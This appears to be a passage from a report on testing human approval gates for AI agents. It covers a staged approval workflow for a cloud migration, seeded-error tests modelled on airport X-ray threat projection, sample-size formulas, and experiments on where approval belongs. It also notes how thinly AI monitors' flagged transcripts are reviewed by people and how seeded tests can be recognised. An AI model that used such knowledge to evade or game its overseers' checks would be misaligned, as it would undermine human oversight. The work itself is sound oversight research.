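The best direct evidence concerns asking people questions about an AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

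The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet people found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that relied on its users' opinions might pick the less effective question. The tasks were writing assignments, and the result may not hold for people who answer the same question many times.

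Forcing people to think doesn't always reduce overreliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures reduced it in one-off decisions, but three versions failed in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. An organization should test a question on its own approvers before requiring them to answer it.

Some proposals are feasible only in certain workplaces. Mitchell and colleagues want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the action. A company can arrange this for a payment or a deletion, but a developer working alone is both the agent's user and its overseer. Mitchell and colleagues also want to remove productivity targets that discourage careful review. Tracking approvers could reveal fatigue, but managers could also use the data to judge staff, and approvers who know what is being measured may learn to meet the measure without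 thinking harder.

In its primer, Data & Society puts more responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents. It argues that effective intervention depends on knowing what the agent can do, seeing what it is doing and being able to control it. Builders often add a pause button or a confirmation prompt because that is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work. Data & Society recommends that organizations name the people who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and give them time and training. It also recommends that buyers insist on access to the agent's records before an incident occurs. These recommendations come from interviews and fieldwork in a laboratory, and nobody has compared organizations that do and don't follow them.

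### One workflow from plan to final review

Suppose a developer wants an agent to move a website to a cloud account that already hosts a live course platform, as Grigorev did. The developer works alone, and the job takes about 200 commands. A reasonable design would have the agent ask for approval four times.

**The plan needs approval.** The agent presents at least two options, a separate account and the shared one, and lists each one's monthly cost and what a mistake could damage. The developer chooses and adds a sentence telling the agent to change only the new site's resources and nothing that belongs to the course platform. The screen includes a question about what the plan assumes. A good answer would be that the state file lists everything that already exists. This gate comes first because the choice of account limits how much damage any later mistake can do.

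**Reading and editing files need no approval.** The agent works on a copy of the site's code with saved versions, and the developer will test the result. The agent can also read the cloud account's settings, but it can contact only a short list of web addresses, so it has few ways to send out any password it finds.

**The agent can create test resources without approval, within a budget.** The developer allows $20, and the agent has to stop if it reaches that limit. Its access key works only for the new site, and software checks its commands. If the agent creates duplicates, they cost a few dollars.

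**Replacing the state file cancels the plan's approval.** A fixed rule detects the change, and the agent has to produce a new plan before it continues. The new plan shows what has changed since the first approval. If the file never changes, the developer gets no prompt. This rule covers the step that Grigorev missed.

**Deleting the duplicates needs approval.** The approval screen shows the limits the developer set and what will stop working. It also lists each resource to be deleted, with its name and creation date taken directly from the cloud account. The approval covers only that list and expires after an hour. A separate program holds the key for deletions and blocks any deletion of the course platform, even if the developer approves it. The developer may still overlook a wrong item, but the worst outcome is now losing part of a new website.

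**Putting the site online needs approval.** The developer tries the main pages of the test version and reads the list of changes. This takes longer than answering a prompt, but it can reveal faults that no single command would show. The approval covers only the tested version. The old site stays available for a week, so the developer can switch back.

**Deleting the old site needs a new approval.** The developer's earlier approval of the duplicates doesn't cover the deletion. By then, a week of ordinary use may have revealed a missing page or a form that nobody tested.

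The design does not require approval of each command. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take 33 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for four five-minute reviews. The developer would also probably be clicking by habit before the deletion came up.

It also doesn't rely on the developer to watch the agent work or interrupt it, though the developer can interrupt at any time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, supervision helped but also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

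There is no second approver either, because the developer works alone and the deletion key doesn't give access to the live platform. A company whose agent had to delete customer records would have more reason to add one. The second approver should decide independently, using the restriction and the list of records.

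## How to test whether an approval gate works

A company that adopted this workflow could not tell from its approval log whether anyone was catching errors. Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Ben, each answer 1,000 requests, 20 of which are bad, and each approves 97%.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Good requests refused | 12 of 980 | 29 of 980 |
| Total approved | 970 | 970 |
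| Detection rate | 90% | 5% |

The company sees 970 approvals and 30 refusals from each of them. Response times help only in extreme cases. If Ben answered in half a second, he could not be reading the requests, but if he spent 20 seconds on each, he could still be looking at the wrong things. Asking him how sure he is would not help much either, since the programmers who missed silent defects were almost as confident as those who fixed them. Even so, 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems in a study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rely mainly on people for evaluation.

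An expert with plenty of time could re-examine a sample of the approvals. The expert would find about two bad requests in 100 of Ben's approvals and probably none in 100 of Ann's. But if only one request in 1,000 were bad, the expert might check hundreds of approvals without learning anything about either reviewer. A test with seeded errors avoids this problem because the tester supplies the bad requests and knows which ones they are.

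### Running a seeded-error test

The tester first needs a collection of errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests inventing failures or replaying near misses from the organization's own records. The tester already knows the right answer to an invented case, but people have to work out the answer to a past case with enough time and resources. The tester can then compare their answers with what approvers catch at their normal workload. If reviewers find 80% of the errors when they have an hour for each case but only 30% in the ordinary queue, a lighter workload might help a great deal. Finding the 20% they miss even with an hour would require better information or more expertise.

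Each seeded error should be one that competent people would agree to refuse. When Turan had a language model play three reviewer roles, its judgments about which actions were risky agreed only moderately across the roles, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a tester seeded a disputed action, an approval might reflect a different tolerance for risk rather than a missed error.

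The next step is to make the bad request look like the others, which is usually easiest to do by altering a real one. If an agent asks to delete five test servers, the tester can add the live database to the list without changing the format or the agent's explanation. The approver should see the usual screen, even if it omits important evidence, because an approver who missed the bad request would then have revealed a fault in the screen.

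The tester also has to make sure that approving a seeded request does no damage. The system that carries out actions should block these requests, because a block there works whatever the agent or the reviewer does. The tester should check the block by approving a few seeded requests before anyone else sees them. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt. Once the reviewer has answered, the system can withdraw the altered request and present the original for a real decision.

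A program then places the seeded requests in the normal queue at random times. Reviewers can know that they are being tested, but neither they nor their managers should know which requests are tests. Random timing also lets the tester compare reviewers' performance at the start and end of a shift.

Finally, the tester records false rejections as well as missed errors, since a reviewer who refused everything would have a detection rate of 100%. Some of the seeded requests should be valid ones that look suspicious, such as deleting a server named "production-old" that is out of use. The tester should also run each bad request through the organization's other checks, because an error that the software screen would have blocked anyway provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

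### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have tested security staff this way for at least 20 years, using a system called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it inserted the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

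The main evidence on whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analyzed about 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation above average went with roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

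Screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the fictional threats. Scores on the fictional threats are therefore better for comparing screeners, or following one group over time, than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After correction for the extra images included because screeners had missed them, 34% showed either a visual flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. A screener could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. Similarly, an approver could learn to recognize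 seeded requests if they always arrive without a project name.

People may also come to recognize the tests. Average scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but the researchers still could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the images. A company that reused the same 30 seeded errors would have this problem much sooner.

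The system may improve detection as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the American system are secret. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

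Seeding can also show when people need a break. A study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, found that screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. But an organization has to collect the results to learn from them. GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration get complete results from its airports and analyze them nationally.

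### Why approvers do better while a test is running

Seeding makes bad requests more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. Suppose one ordinary request in 1,000 is bad and a tester adds 30 more. Reviewers now see about 31 times as many bad requests, so they will probably catch a larger share than they would without the test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect inflated results: reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

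The laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* show that the improvement can be selective. In one, 81 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The researchers added trials that always contained a target, which was one letter in 80% of these trials and the other in 20%. Detection of the letter added more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. If every seeded error is a deletion, approvers may therefore get better at noticing deletions but hardly any better at noticing leaks of private data.

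Keeping the answers from reviewers would not remove the bias, because people who never learned which answers were right also got better at detecting the frequently added letter. Feedback can still change the size of the bias. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which feedback after every answer made people more inclined to say that no target was there, since nearly all of it confirmed that none was. Feedback given only during bursts of frequent targets had the opposite effect. Approvers who learned the right answer only for seeded errors would probably also come to think that errors are common, which can raise false rejections. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only one of seven remedies that helped people find rare targets, but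 they also increased false alarms.

A tester can reduce the bias by seeding rarely over a long period, as Evans and colleagues did when they spread their mammograms over nine months. A tester can also seed at two rates and compare the results. If reviewers catch 60% of errors when one request in 50 is seeded and 45% when one in 500 is, they probably catch fewer than 45% when no requests are seeded. An organization could also seed permanently, as airports do, so that the extra alertness becomes part of how the gate normally works, at least for errors that resemble the seeded ones.

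### Proposals to make the tests routine

US banking agencies left AI agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, so banks have no shared way to show that an agent stays within its limits. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft dated September. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks.

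The draft sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. An agent with an approval step still counts as T3 if the log shows that people accept proposals by reflex.

Hsu and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that approval is real: how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, whether the screen shows them the affected resource and the consequences, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the results of "habituation testing", their name for seeding. In this test, the tester periodically inserts materially wrong proposals and blocks them before they take effect.

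The first few measures can reveal an empty approval but can't confirm that an approval is real, since Ann and Ben have the same rejection rate and could take equally long. A manager who feared losing the T2 rating could also easily manipulate these measures by telling approvers to refuse a few more requests. The sampled reviews and seeded errors are much stronger evidence. However, the draft's section on evaluating approval sets no minimum detection rate, so a bank whose approvers stop 20% of seeded errors could argue that it had passed. The draft's rule that a bank's claim about an agent can lapse when the model or its tools change is more useful, because a new model may make errors that the old test did not include.

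Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want AI companies to report similar results to the government. They are concerned that these companies are handing their own research and its supervision to AI agents. They propose measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and how often people override flawed proposals on major decisions, such as whether to release a model. US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. For example, clinical laboratories must process samples with known results that are hidden from staff.

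A test of the whole system would reveal little about the people in it. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. If those were selected at random, only about one in 2,000 seeded flaws would reach a person, even if the monitors flagged them all. To find out how well the reviewers catch flaws, the tester would have to put some directly into their queue. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, such a test on the human reviewers behind these monitors.

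### How many seeded errors are enough

The margin of error depends on the number of seeded errors, n, and the detection rate, d:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) ÷ n)

The factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a margin of five percentage points, a test needs about 385 seeded errors if the detection rate is 50%, the rate that requires the most errors, and about 140 if it is 90%. A company that only wants to know whether its approvers are more like Ann or Ben could probably find out with 20.

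A perfect score needs a different calculation, because the formula would give a margin of zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n attempts is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. Approvers who catch 60 seeded errors in a row could still be missing up to 5% of such errors. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 catches in a row.

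Both calculations assume that the answers are independent, but one careless person may miss many errors. Hossain and colleagues point out that treating their 960 decisions as independent would have overstated the precision of their results, because each participant made 12 decisions and the scenarios recurred. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers. If 20 people each answer 20 seeded requests and r is 0.1, their 400 answers give only as much information as about 138 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to about 8. Testing more people is therefore better than testing the same people more often.

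Scoring individuals takes longer still. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 threats per screener. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one of them is seeded, answering 214 seeded prompts would take most of a working year. At that rate, a team of 20 developers would answer 385 seeded prompts in about four weeks, which is enough to judge the gate but not each person.

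### An experiment on where approval belongs

Seeding errors at a single gate can't show whether approval would work better at another stage. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same errors at different stages and keep everything else the same. Suppose an agent is going to delete a database that another team still uses. The researchers would run each task in a copy of the real system and randomly assign it to one of five groups.

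| Group | What the person sees | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps, including the deletion | Change or refuse the plan |
| Authorization | The exact command and what it will delete | Refuse the command |
| Execution | The agent at work | Stop it partway |
| Review | The finished work and a log | Have the damage undone |
| No person | – | – |

All five groups would keep the same software screen, automatic tests and backups. The test would measure the harm that remains after those checks have run and staff have restored what they can. Counting the errors that reviewers catch would overstate the benefit of review, because a reviewer may notice a deletion that nobody can reverse. The group with no human reviewer would show how much harm the other checks leave for a reviewer to prevent.

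People in the four groups with an approver should get the same total time. Otherwise a group that spent 30 minutes on review might beat one that spent five minutes on the plan only because it had more time. The researchers should also count false rejections.

The experiment should include a realistic share of errors that arise only after the plan, even though the plan group can't catch them. Reporting the results separately by the stage where each error began would let organizations draw different conclusions depending on whether their agents mostly plan badly or mostly carry out good plans badly.

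The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% of errors leading to harm, the researchers would need about 390 flawed tasks in each of the five groups, or 1,950 in all. If one task in 20 were flawed, to keep errors fairly rare, the experiment would need 39,000 tasks. That is too many for most universities, but not for a company with thousands of developers using its agents.

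No published experiment on AI agents seems to have done this. The closest is a study by He and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to take part in planning, execution, both or neither. But the errors came from the agent and were not placed at random, no group reviewed only the finished work, and the researchers measured correct results rather than harm. People in a pilot study had also rated all three tasks with flawed plans as riskier and all three with correct plans as safer, so the study can't separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a task that feels risky.

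### Taking a gate away

The most direct way to test what a gate adds is to remove it for a random sample of requests and compare the harm with and without it. This test measures only harm that no other check prevented, and it relies on errors that agents really make.

Testing a gate by removing it is difficult because real errors are rare. If one request in 1,000 is bad and the approver stops half of them, 10,000 requests would lead to about five harmful actions with the gate and about ten without it. Chance could easily produce that difference. Detecting it reliably would take about 47,000 requests in each group, so this test suits a gate that handles many requests and where mistakes do little harm better than one that a company uses twice a month.

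Unlike seeding errors, removing the gate can also measure whether people prepare requests more carefully when they expect someone to check them. But if a program drops the gate for random requests without telling anyone, the people preparing them will still expect a check. The company would have to remove the gate openly for whole teams, and include enough teams to average out the differences between them.

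A company can safely test a gate by removing it only if staff can undo the action and have practiced doing so. Any loss should have a firm limit, such as a spending cap, and should not fall on outsiders who never agreed to the test. The company should decide in advance what would end the test, for example a single loss above $1,000. Editing files in a project with saved versions would qualify, but deleting a live database, paying a supplier, sending customers' records, prescribing a drug or carrying out a military strike would not.

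For actions like these, the approver can still refuse requests while the tester runs the refused ones in a copy of the system. If an approver refused 30 requests and only two caused damage in the copy that the other checks missed, the company would know what the refusals prevented and how many were unnecessary. A copy can show a deleted table or a broken website, but not how a customer would have reacted to a message.

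No AI company appears to have published a randomized removal test for human approval of agents' actions. Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, but users chose the mode themselves, so the comparison wasn't randomized. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor could run a randomized test on low-risk actions, since each already has software that screens actions and could take over when the approval prompt is removed.
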